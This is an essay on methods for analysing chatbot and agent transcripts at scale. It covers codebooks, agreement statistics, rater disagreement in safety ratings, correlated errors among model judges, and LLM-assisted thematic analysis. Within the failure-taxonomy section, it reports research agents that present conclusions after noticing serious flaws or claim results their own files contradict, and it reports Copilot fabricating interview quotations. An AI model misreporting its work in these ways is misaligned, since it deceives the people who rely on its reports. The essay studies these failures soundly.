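Clustering software groups texts by similarity without instructions about what to look for, so it can find things nobody suspected. But it tends to group them by subject. Conversations about a fake bakery review, a late essay and a doctor's note would probably land in three different clusters, even if the chatbot does the same thing in all of them. Drawing a few conversations from every cluster gives a more varied sample than a random draw, which would probably miss the small clusters. It helps much less with finding a rare behaviour spread across many subjects.

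### Two precedents from social science

Sociologists faced this problem before they had language models. *Big data, qualitative style* (Davidson, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of how men and women of different generations talk about care and intimacy. The researchers had about 700 transcripts, diaries and field notes from six earlier projects, more than they could read.

Their breadth-and-depth method has four steps, which they compare to archaeology. They begin with a survey from the air, recording who took part in each project, when and for what purpose, and assemble the files into a new collection. They then use software to map the surface by finding keywords, words that one group uses unusually often compared with another. In the third step, the "test pits", they read extracts of about 200 words around a sample of each keyword's occurrences, and drop the keyword if many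 of the extracts are ambiguous or irrelevant. Finally, they choose whole cases to read in depth, and they advise reserving more time for this than for the test pits.

Davidson and colleagues put "themes" in quotation marks when describing the keyword step, because patterns of words seldom have the coherent meaning that a theme needs. They also recommend reading extracts from parts of the data that look unpromising. If older men use few words for intimacy, reading fewer of their extracts would distort the comparison between generations. An evaluator comparing two chatbots could make the same mistake by reading mostly transcripts that contain apologies, if one chatbot seldom apologises.

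The method ends with the close reading. Davidson and colleagues do not count how often their interpretation holds across the 700 files, because they want to understand how social processes work. They warn that combining small unrepresentative samples never produces a representative one. The same warning applies to a safety team that pools five red-team collections.

Nelson (2017), in *Computational Grounded Theory*, does go back to the whole collection. Grounded theory builds theories from data instead of testing existing ones, and Nelson adds computing to it in three steps. As an example, Nelson compares writings by four women's organisations, one in Chicago and one in New York from each of the first two waves of American feminism.

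In the first step, software listed the words that distinguished the organisations and sorted the texts into topics. The Chicago lists were full of concrete words such as "hospital" and "school", while the New York lists had more abstract ones, such as "history" and "oppression". Nelson had not noticed this when reading the texts sentence by sentence. In the second step, Nelson read the ten most typical texts for each of twelve common topics. The Chicago groups met particular needs, with public baths in one period and pregnancy tests in the other, while the New York groups generalised from individual women's experiences to claims about society. Nelson also found that New York texts mentioned individuals more often and Chicago texts mentioned institutions more often, which the word lists had not suggested. In the third step, a researcher tests by computer whether such patterns hold across the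 collection.

*Computational grounded theory revisited* objects that this lets the computer lead the analysis. It disputes the assumptions that software returns natural clusters of meaning, that a researcher can understand texts after limited immersion in them, and that indirect validation is enough. Nelson largely grants the point about clusters, acknowledging that one collection can be grouped in hundreds of reasonable ways. Nelson chose 40 topics because that number was useful. With 20, the software put car maintenance together with sexually transmitted infections, and with 50 it split the classes at one Chicago organisation into three topics.

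The point about immersion is harder to answer. The ten texts Nelson lists as most typical of the topic "movement history" are all sections of a single article from 1973. Someone who read only those would learn one writer's view of the movement's history. Evaluators who read only the top-scoring transcripts in each cluster run the same risk.

### Taxonomies of agent failure

AI researchers have mostly used the compromise to explain why agents fail. A well-known example is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST (2025), which covers systems of several language-model agents working together. A team at Berkeley read more than 150 trajectories by hand and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories. An early abstract, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, has 18 modes in four categories, so the list changed considerably before it was final. Three annotators then labelled 15 trajectories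 independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, and the team set up a model to apply the list at scale. With 14 modes and only 15 trajectories, some modes probably came up once or not at all, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on those.

A list like this is easy to apply elsewhere. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, used it with IBM researchers to diagnose agents that handle faults in IT systems. But a model will sort trajectories into the 14 modes whether or not they suit the new setting. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its taxonomy reflects the datasets, models and coordination methods it drew on, and recommends extending it before relying on it for deployed systems. The choice of model can also affect the counts. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges given the same records and definitions may still disagree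 about fine-grained failure labels.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a longer list, of 45 failure patterns, to agents that carry out scientific research. The researchers built 100 tasks from published papers. Each task gave the agent the state of the field and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's answer. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, producing 800 trajectories that averaged 92 steps. Three experts labelled the same 50 trajectories, revised the list and started again. In the fifth round, their kappa was 0.85.

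An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then judged all 800 trajectories. It could open the code, data and logs and rerun calculations, and it had to support every problem it reported with something checkable, such as a line number or an exact figure. Access to the files matters because some failures are invisible in the final report. In one trajectory, the agent being judged reported that pruning a neural network had halved its energy use, but its results file showed no change. On the 50 labelled trajectories, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single call. The judge also had more detailed instructions than that model, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the files.

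The most common pattern was noticing a serious flaw and reporting the conclusion anyway, which the judge found in 82.5% of cases. One agent reported that a simple model had forecast a building's energy load 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review section, the agent called this finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network was almost certainly broken, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. A person probably had to see this pattern in a few trajectories before anyone could count it.

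The count itself is less reliable. Fei and colleagues tested the judge on the same 50 trajectories that the experts had used to refine the taxonomy, which probably made it look more accurate than it is. They report agreement only for all patterns combined, and say that the frequency of each pattern therefore includes an unknown amount of judge error. If the judge's average error rates held throughout, about 1,860 of its 12,712 labels would be wrong and it would have missed about 2,600 others. The total would be only 5% too low, but the count for any one pattern could be much less accurate. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of patterns that includes the 82.5% one, because failures that require judging the agent's thinking are harder to agree on.

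It is also unclear who found the patterns. According to the main text, experts found them by examining complete trajectories without a checklist. According to an appendix, the taxonomy came from a phase in which the judge reported whatever defects it could find. If the judge supplied the patterns, its later agreement with the experts is weaker evidence, because the experts would have been using categories that already suited it.

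In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 trajectories, totalling more than 63,000 steps, from coding agents that work through the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then reviewed each full trajectory, checked the evidence and made the final decision on every label.

In each of the 1,184 failed runs, three steps were marked: the decisive error (median roughly step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (step 16). In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place and noticed nothing wrong until step 23. Nobody could identify step 2 as the decisive error without knowing how the run ended, so a scanner that reads a few steps at a time would not work for finding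 such errors.

The two annotators' kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. However, both were reviewing the same draft. If the draft names step 7 and both accept it, they agree even if neither would have picked it alone. Hiding the draft from one annotator on a random subset would show how much the draft affects agreement. The procedure also takes a lot of time. Two readers would need about 41,700 hours between them for 250,000 five-minute conversations, so it suits collections of one or two thousand.

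### What a frozen codebook loses

A reflexive analyst would object that all of this stops being reflexive once somebody freezes the codebook. The six phases of reflexive thematic analysis show how far that objection holds.

| Phase | Conversations that people read | Conversations that only the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | The analyst reads them all, more than once | Nobody gets to know them |
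| Coding | Codes split, merge and change | The model applies the codes it has |
| Generating initial themes | The analyst builds themes from the codes | The themes arrive ready-made |
| Developing and reviewing themes | Awkward cases can overturn a theme | An awkward case is just a "no" |
| Defining and naming themes | A paragraph explains a central idea | A rule says what counts as a match |
| Writing up | The analyst argues from extracts | The team reports counts |

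The complaints handler's study of the forty transcripts shows what can be lost with the approach in the right-hand column. If the codebook had been frozen before the handler split the code "apologises", a model would have put apologies for a refusal and expressions of sympathy under the same code in every transcript, and its agreement with the codebook could still have been excellent. Nine transcripts led the handler to rebuild a theme. The model would have coded them as "apology: yes, gave way: no" and left the theme unchanged.

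Turning the theme into a rule also changes what it means. "Making amends for a refusal" is a claim that the chatbot's template compensates the tester for a supposed insult. A rule can only check for things such as a complaint, an apology and partial help, in that order. Suppose a user complains, the chatbot apologises, and the user then explains that they really did eat at the bakery. If the chatbot then helps with the review, the conversation may match the rule even though the chatbot isn't making amends.

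The objection is correct about the conversations that only the model codes, because there the team is doing codebook work. But the analyst finished reading the sample before the team froze the codebook, and that reading is no less reflexive because a model later applies the codebook to other conversations. A team can describe the two parts of its study separately, as long as it doesn't present the model's labels as though a person had interpreted each conversation.

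A fixed list also has a practical drawback, because nothing prompts the model to report what the list lacks. The automated pipeline in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recovered most of the failure modes in human-built lists and also found some that those lists had missed, such as agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out.

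Going back to the data after the machine coding can fix part of this problem. Gillespie et al. (2024), in *Multi-resolution design*, propose moving repeatedly between close reading and counting on the same data, so that each informs the other. An analyst could read some of the conversations that the model flagged, some that it marked as unclear, and a random selection of the rest. The random selection is important because the model picks out the other conversations using the existing codebook.

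This makes revision possible again, and it lets the analyst test a theme on conversations that did not help to create it. Human coders who have labelled thousands of conversations will resist splitting a code, whereas a model can recode everything as often as the budget allows. However, the analyst will still be unfamiliar with most of the data, having read perhaps 1,000 of the 250,000 conversations after three rounds.

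### From 400 conversations to a reported claim

Suppose a chatbot's developer wants to know whether it also makes amends to real users after refusing a request, and has permission to read all 250,000 conversations from one month. One workable design has four stages. The results below are invented.

1. The complaints handler reads 400 conversations twice, which takes about 67 hours. Of these, 300 are a random sample of the whole month. The other 100 are a random sample of conversations in which a scanner found a user objecting to a refusal. The handler codes them openly and develops themes. Two of the 300 and 31 of the 100 show the chatbot making amends.
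2. The handler writes the theme up as a rule, with examples, exclusions and an "unclear" category. The security tester, who had read the bakery transcript quite differently, tries the rule on conversations the handler has not used. They discuss the mismatches and rewrite the parts that only the handler could follow.
3. A model applies the rule to all 250,000 conversations. The handler reads 100 that it flagged and 100 that it marked as unclear, which takes another 17 hours. In several of the unclear ones, the chatbot thanks the user for explaining instead of apologising, then hands over part of what it had refused. The handler decides that this is the same pattern, revises both the theme and the rule, and has the model start again.
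4. The team now freezes the rule. The final run flags 2,000 conversations. Without seeing the model's labels, people check a fresh random sample of 500 flagged conversations and 1,500 unflagged ones, which takes about 167 hours. They find the pattern in 350 of the flagged conversations and 3 of the unflagged ones.

Scaled up, the 350 represent 1,400 conversations and the 3 missed cases about 500. The total of 1,900 is roughly 0.8% of the month's conversations, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.1%. Most of that width comes from the missed cases, because each represents 165 conversations. The main reading takes about 250 hours, a little over 1% of the time needed to read everything.

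The developer's report could then contain some sentences and not others:

| Sentence | Does the design support it? |
|---|---|
| "In conversations we read, the chatbot treated some refusals as offences to make up for." | Yes. Readers can judge the interpretation from the extracts. |
| "About 0.8% of the month's conversations fit our definition of making amends." | Yes, with the interval and the definition beside it. |
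| "The chatbot makes amends in 31% of conversations where a user objects to a refusal." | Only for objections that the scanner found. It may have missed the politer ones. |
| "Making amends is less common than it was last month." | No. The team would have to check the model's labels on last month's conversations too. |
| "The chatbot does not give way to users in any other manner." | No. The model looked for one pattern. |
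| "We carried out a reflexive thematic analysis of 250,000 conversations." | No. The handler did that with the conversations read closely, and the model applied a rule to the rest. |

If the developer retrains the chatbot to stop apologising for refusals, the flagged rate will probably fall. The chatbot might now hold firm, or it might give way in a form the rule doesn't describe. The team couldn't tell which until the handler had read a new sample.

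## Whether disagreement between coders is error or information

In the invented study of a month's conversations, the complaints handler and the security tester discussed their mismatches and rewrote parts of the rule. Rewriting the rule fixes the problem if the mismatches came from gaps in it. If they came from the complaints handler's ten years of phone calls and the tester's years of break-ins, the two coders only decided whose reading the model would apply.

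People who treat coding as measurement expect most disagreement between coders to come from gaps in the code definitions or coders' mistakes, which better definitions and training should reduce or remove. Reflexive analysts don't think a passage has one correct code, so they expect much of the disagreement to remain.

### What each view predicts

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement over whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Some raters misunderstand the task or do it badly. Sometimes the policy is unclear, for example when it bans "offensive language" without saying whether a teacher may quote it. Other raters understand the task and the policy but disagree about what is harmful.

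Each cause of disagreement should produce a different pattern. Disagreement from misunderstanding should shrink with training. Disagreement from an unclear policy should be concentrated in particular cases and shrink when somebody rewrites the policy. Disagreement from differences in values should persist after both training and rewriting, and vary with who the rater is. If the reflexive analysts are right, disagreement should also grow with the amount of interpretation a category requires.

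Disagreement that survives good training is evidence against the noise view, but disagreement that disappears is only weak evidence for it, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. A team could add the line "changing the subject counts as a safe reply" to its instructions and get near-perfect agreement, even though raters who thought that changing the subject was harmful would still think so.

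### Agreement on broad and fine categories

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* allows a direct comparison between broad and narrow codes, because its codebook has three levels: 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow "leaf" categories. In one trajectory, a coding agent remarked that it could not run a Django web server to test its changes, and submitted them anyway. The remark counts as "evaluating" at the top level, "evaluating without ground truth" at the next, and "recognize knowledge boundary" at the leaf. Another coder might reasonably code the same remark as a decision to stop.

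Kappa fell at each level, whoever did the coding:

| Level | Two people | A person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65–0.68 |

The columns use different samples, with 90 quotes for the two people and 36 for the comparison with models. The figures for three models also leave out any passage that at least one of them did not identify as showing a behaviour, which probably makes the models' results look better than they are. So the table is better evidence for the fall within each column than for differences between columns.

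Some of the fall in agreement is built into the codebook, because two coders who choose different actions cannot then choose the same leaf. The two people gave the same action to 86% of the quotes, the same sub-action to 48% and the same leaf to 30%. When they agreed on the action, they agreed on the sub-action only 56% of the time, and when they agreed on the sub-action, they agreed on the leaf 61% of the time. Leaves were therefore no harder to agree on than sub-actions once the coders had agreed on the level above. Most of the disagreement began at the sub-action level, where the coders had to say what kind of evaluating or reasoning the agent was doing.

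Clearer definitions did not resolve the disagreement. Two of the researchers had discussed and clarified the ambiguous definitions, then coded 20 new sentences, reaching a kappa of 0.72 for sub-actions. But those sentences came from research papers and already described the behaviour in terms much like the codebook's ("formulates a comprehensive analysis workflow"). On real trajectories, where coders have to work out what the agent is doing, kappa was 0.44.

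Agreement is much higher when a label depends on something visible. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label what coding agents were doing at each step, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or running tests. Few people would dispute that an agent running "pytest" is testing. The model and human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.93 on 15,610 labels from 200 trajectories. Each trajectory had only one human annotator, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

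Coders can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the flaws that human experts found in software design proposals, such as a scheduling rule that could let two jobs block each other. Two people checked agents' answers against 852 fixed criteria and disagreed on about one in ten (kappa 0.75). A single model verdict matched a person's about as often as the two people's verdicts matched each other (kappa 0.74).

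These results fit the reflexive prediction that disagreement grows with interpretation. So does the trouble Fei and colleagues had with failures that require judging an agent's thinking. But neither shows that the disagreement is informative, because tired people choosing among 120 overlapping categories will also pick the wrong one more often. One way to find out would be to have both coders label the same quotes again a month later. If each repeats their own earlier labels but still disagrees with the other, they are reading the quotes differently. If their own labels change too, much of the disagreement is noise.

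### Rater background and safety labels

The best-known evidence that disagreement depends on who the coders are comes from safety ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by age group and ethnicity, to rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most studies.

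Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. In 30% of all the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random errors would produce this imbalance only if one group made far more of them than the other, so the two groups were probably applying different standards.

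In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) matched raters to the groups under attack. When red-teamers tried to elicit hate speech about a group, members of that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters seemed more likely to object when the model didn't counter a user's hateful remark.

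A nine-point gap matters to a company deciding whether its model produces hate speech, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was about 0.5 across the study. Weidinger and colleagues normally gave a dialogue to raters from the targeted group, so people who shared that background must often have disagreed. Some disagreed because they read the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule.

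Later work makes the link between disagreement and raters' backgrounds look less regular. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested how well raters' demographics predicted their ratings in several datasets. Agreement was similarly poor for the DICES safety ratings (alpha 0.24) and a large set of toxicity ratings (0.27). Demographics, especially age, predicted the toxicity ratings well but were only weakly related to the safety ratings. Politeness ratings had the highest agreement (0.44) but still differed strongly by race. The level of agreement therefore does not show whether raters' backgrounds contribute to their disagreement.

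Oesterling and colleagues reanalyzed the DICES ratings to find out what the raters objected to. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicted the rater's labels from the conversation's content, such as false claims or a model changing the subject. They then compared these rules with those that predicted the experts' labels.

They found all three causes. Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to rate only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials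 tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The evidence is strongest for the misunderstood task, because the raters' answers can be checked against the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues report 123 raters, so they may have included the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed. If so, some of the misunderstanding could be carelessness. The group differences are more tentative, because comparing many groups on 350 conversations will turn up some rules that fit one group and not another by chance. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that background causes the differences.

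A single low alpha reflected all of these disagreements, which makes it hard for an evaluator to interpret. Retraining would have helped the raters who were judging the wrong speaker. It would only have taught those who thought a chatbot should correct a flat-earther to keep that view to themselves.

### What happens when two models discuss their codes

Human coders often settle disagreements by talking. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, do the same. The copies coded classroom dialogue, human rights cases, comments on music and medical abstracts, using five labels from each field and 500 examples per label. For each example, a copy could mark the label as present, absent or undecidable.

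When the two copies chose different labels, they exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. If they reached agreement, they wrote a new labelling rule for similar cases. Both copies then coded the whole dataset again, using the discussions and new rules.

The two coders' kappa was above 0.85 for every label, which most journals would accept. But both coders were the same model with its randomness turned off for the coding, so their high agreement is unsurprising. They matched the existing human labels much less well, with an average F1 score of 0.68 and a range from 0.31 to 0.89, though a newer model would probably score higher.

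Accuracy was 0.60 on the cases where the copies had disagreed or given up, only somewhat lower than on the rest. Because such cases were uncommon, most of the mistakes must have been in cases where both copies agreed. A team that sent only the disputed cases to a person would miss those mistakes.

Whether the discussions helped depended on the label. Accuracy improved more for labels where the copies first gave many "undecidable" answers and then gave few when they coded again. The number of open conflicts at the start made no clear difference. The second round of coding was more accurate for labels where the copies had argued longer and settled fewer of their disputes, so reaching consensus was not in itself a good sign.

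Kim and Mitchell suggest that long arguments over borderline cases make the limits of a code clearer. They may be right, but the labels with stubborn disputes may also have been easier ones, where the copies got the ordinary examples right and argued only about the borderline ones. The study measured associations, most of them fairly small, and did not assign labels to long or short discussions at random.

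The transcripts of the discussions make the first explanation harder to believe. In one, the copies argued about whether "what about negative harmony" was a real question. One called it rhetorical and the other called it an inquiry, and each then repeated its position in slightly different words while expressing appreciation for the other's perspective. They seldom asked each other questions and did not draw on personal experience as human coders do.

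### Why models agree when they are wrong

Using different models instead of copies of one model helps less than one might expect, because most large models learn from much the same text and their developers train them towards similar ideas of a good answer. If several of them have learned that "I cannot give legal advice" usually begins a refusal, they may all code the conversation about the landlord's deposit as a refusal, even though the chatbot went on to draft the letter.

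*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) looked for shared mistakes in nine models that labelled the same items. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51, about 5% of the total. About half of the confusions on those items came from labelling something a contradiction when it wasn't, so the models seem to have shared a tendency to overuse that label.

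The size of the problem depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. However large k becomes, the result can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 2.6.

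*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same effect in a panel of ten models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Its researchers had predicted that models from the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors than others. Models from the same family did on one dataset, but neither family nor prompt style nor training seed explained most of the shared errors. A team therefore can't eliminate them just by using models from different companies.

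The judges in SLR-Eval were more accurate, but voting still added little. Three recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each judged every criterion three times. On the 763 criteria where the two human reviewers agreed, the published figures imply that a single model verdict matched the reviewers about 94.5% of the time. The majority of all nine verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time. If the nine verdicts' errors had been independent, the majority should have matched the reviewers on all 763 criteria, but it differed from them on about 32.

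Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since nine competent judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Cases where every model rejects the human label are therefore worth having a person reread, in case the key needs correcting.

People share blind spots too. The DICES crowd raters agreed with one another on many conversations that the experts considered unsafe. Researchers can address this by recruiting people with different life experiences, as Weidinger and colleagues did when they matched raters to the group under attack. It is much less clear how to get comparable variety from models.

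The usual substitute is a prompt that gives the model a role. Oesterling and colleagues tested their method with a simple version of this, telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The labels differed as instructed, which shows that a prompt can produce a disagreement its author can describe in advance. The security tester's code for the bakery template, "same review with one word missing", was useful because nobody had thought of it. A model told to read like a security tester might produce a similar code, but it would have the same training as the model told to read like a complaints handler, so a team would have to test whether the two make different mistakes.

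### Which categories an agreement score describes well

An agreement score is most useful for facts about the record, such as whether an agent ran the tests, and least useful for codes such as "goodwill gesture".

Many of the categories that safety teams care about fall in between:

| Category | Example | What low agreement may mean | What high agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | The agent ran the tests | Somebody slipped, or the definition has a gap | Whether the coders share a misreading |
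| Rule with a disputed edge | The agent refused, where giving up might count | The definition does not settle the edge cases | Whether the line is in a useful place |
| Harm to people | The reply is hate speech | Carelessness, an unclear policy or different values | Whether people outside the rater pool would agree |
| Implied meaning | The template is a goodwill gesture | The analysts noticed different things | Whether one analyst has learned to copy another |

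A number is not enough for the two middle rows. When coders dispute the edge of a category, a team can sort the mismatches by type, rewrite the definition, test it on new transcripts and record what it decided in the rewrite. When they disagree about harm, the team can report the rates for different groups of raters beside the overall rate, as Weidinger and colleagues did, and keep the minority's reasons. A majority vote would have discarded the few labels behind the DICES raters' complaint about changing the subject, even though the complaint revealed a real gap in the policy.

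It also helps to report agreement for each category separately. A codebook that contains both "ran the tests" and "recognized the limits of its knowledge" can have a respectable average kappa because the first category is common and easy to code. Readers would then trust the second without evidence that coders agreed on it.

When all the coders are models, people should still check some of the coding, even when agreement on a visible event is high. They should include transcripts on which all the models agree.

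## How language models compare with human analysts

A model can match a human analyst in some ways and fall short in others, so it helps to judge four outcomes separately. Faithful quotation means the words a model attributes to a transcript are in it. Coverage means finding what human analysts found. Depth means interpreting the text instead of sorting it by subject. Novelty means finding something worth knowing that people missed.

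Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others. A model could quote the forty transcripts about dishonesty perfectly, find every apology that the complaints handler found, and still report nothing deeper than "responses to objections". Most tests reward coverage in a way that penalizes novelty, because researchers use the human analysis as the answer key and a good idea that isn't in the key looks like a mistake.

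### Copilot and five published datasets

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot chatbot on five health studies whose researchers had published both a thematic analysis and the data behind it. In September 2024 the team uploaded each dataset to Copilot and used a single prompt to request every phase of the analysis, with four to eight themes, supporting quotations and the number of participants behind each theme, all within 800 words. Copilot took between 61 and 123 seconds. Jowsey is also the lead author of the open letter against AI in reflexive analysis.

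Two researchers then checked each report. On average, Copilot had fabricated 57.5% of its quotations, meaning that the checkers found nothing like them in the data, and had changed the wording of another 6.5%. Results varied widely between datasets. All 14 quotations from one set of interviews were accurate, but in a set about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. The checkers also could not find 14.8% of the published papers' quotations in the data, though some of these probably come from 39 interviews that one team had not released.

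Coverage was also poor. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. In the parenting study, 21 of the 33 participants were practitioners who work with such parents, but all eight of Copilot's themes were about the parents. It did better on a study of health workers in India, where three of its five themes resembled themes among the original five. In two of the other studies, the original researchers examined how participants' language reflected its social context. The prompt did not ask Copilot to do that, so the low overlap in those two studies is weak evidence about its ability.

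*Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025), published that November, replaced the supplementary tables and figure that break the results down by dataset, saying only that the originals were incorrect. It did not revise the averages in the article. The figure of seven in eight, which De Paoli reproduces, may predate the correction.

The experiment is good evidence of what happens when someone uploads everything and asks for a finished analysis, which is probably how many busy people would use a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence for Jowsey and colleagues' claim that such systems cannot interpret latent meaning, because they tried one tool with one prompt and no follow-up questions. They acknowledge that other prompts might have done better and that the results may not apply to other models or later versions of Copilot.

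### The same interviews, one at a time

De Paoli thought the design overloaded Copilot so badly that it was bound to fail. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) explain one likely reason in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a chatbot given dozens of transcripts may drop part of them without warning. Accuracy can also fall as the input gets longer, even when all of it fits.

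In December 2025, De Paoli reanalysed the parenting interviews with GPT-4o, by then an old model. A script sent it one interview at a time and asked for codes, each with a description and a quotation. The next step merged duplicate codes across pairs of interviews, then across pairs of the merged lists, until one list remained. This reduced 273 codes to 84. Further prompts grouped the codes into themes.

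| | Copilot test | De Paoli's reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o, December 2025 |
| Input | Whole dataset at once | One interview at a time |
| Instructions | One prompt for every phase | Separate prompts for coding, merging and themes |
| Quotations | 7 of 8 fabricated, 1 altered | 21 sampled and all traced, 4 of them shortened |
| Themes | 8 for parents, none for practitioners | 8 for parents, 6 for practitioners |
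| Who compared the themes | Members of the research team | De Paoli alone |

The reanalysis shows that Copilot's failure on this dataset was not inevitable. It can't show which change made the difference, because De Paoli changed the model, the prompts and the data input method at once.

The improvement in quotation is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Even if De Paoli drew the 21 quotations at random, finding no fabrications among them is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13%. The model also shortened four of the quotations. In the one that De Paoli prints, a practitioner complains that there is never any childcare, then mentions school holidays and calls such provision basic. The model joined the two ends of the remark without marking the omission, which Jowsey and colleagues would probably have counted as a modified quotation. Still, faithful quotation is the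 easiest of the four outcomes to secure, because a program can search the transcripts for every quotation and discard any it cannot find, as DeTAILS does.

Estimates of how many human themes a model finds depend on who judged the matches. De Paoli compared the model's themes with the 11 published ones, mostly by their labels, and found a counterpart for nine. Some of the pairs are loose, such as "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges" and "Managing emotions" with "Need for Tailored Interventions". One of the two unmatched themes, the impact of trauma, appeared when De Paoli had the model analyse both groups of interviews together. For that run, De Paoli asked for 14 sub-themes because the published analysis had about that many, which nobody analysing new data would know.

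De Paoli replies that the Copilot team had also judged by labels. That makes the two comparisons equally weak. Twenty of the model's quotations also appear in the original paper, which is a better sign of coverage because choosing the same passage doesn't depend on how anyone reads a label.

One of those passages also shows a difference in depth. A parent says that their own mother was at one end of the scale and they were at the other, when there should have been some kind of middle. The original researchers coded this as "Lack of parenting model", which suggests why the parent struggled. The model coded it as "Parenting Reflection and Experience", which would fit almost anything a parent said in these interviews.

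### Judging the output instead of the machine

De Paoli defends Turing's approach of judging a machine by what it produces because, strictly speaking, we can't settle whether other people understand what they read either. De Paoli examines the model together with the person who divides up the data, writes the prompts, looks at the results and tries again, and asks whether the two can produce an analysis "close enough" to a human analyst's. One bad report from one prompt therefore can't settle what they can do together. De Paoli does not think the reanalysis was better than the original study.

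This comparison is a reasonable way to study the outputs, and it lets people who disagree about machine understanding look at the same evidence. But De Paoli never says how closely the results must match, and writes that we should expect different analysts to reach different results. If a match counts in the model's favour and a mismatch is only normal variation, the model can hardly fail. A fairer test would have two people analyse the same interviews separately, measure how much their results differ, and then check whether the model's results differ from either person's by more than that.

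De Paoli also knew which answers came from the machine, while Turing's judge did not. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) came closer to Turing's design in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*. Between March and July 2025, they tested o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers, which two researchers had already coded. Four experts then compared the human and machine codes without knowing which were which, using a scoring guide based on Braun and Clarke's criteria. They preferred the machine's codes 61% of the time.

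That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't produce useful codes, but it needs some qualification. The prompt had gone through eight versions, with experts commenting on earlier output, while the human codes came from a finished study and weren't revised in this way. The experts also found that the models split the data into needless fragments, missed latent meanings and sometimes produced themes with unclear boundaries. The models may have missed latent meanings partly because they were prompted to code for explicit meaning, even though the scoring guide gave its highest marks to codes that balanced explicit and deeper meanings.

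Experts who don't know whether a human or a model produced the codes can judge their depth, and could judge their novelty if asked which codes taught them something. Comparing the codes with the published themes can't provide these judgments, however fair the judge is.

### Where the 80% and 30% figures come from

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, 2026) reviews 42 studies published by December 2025. According to its summary, models often agreed with people on more than 80% of descriptive themes but on only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones.

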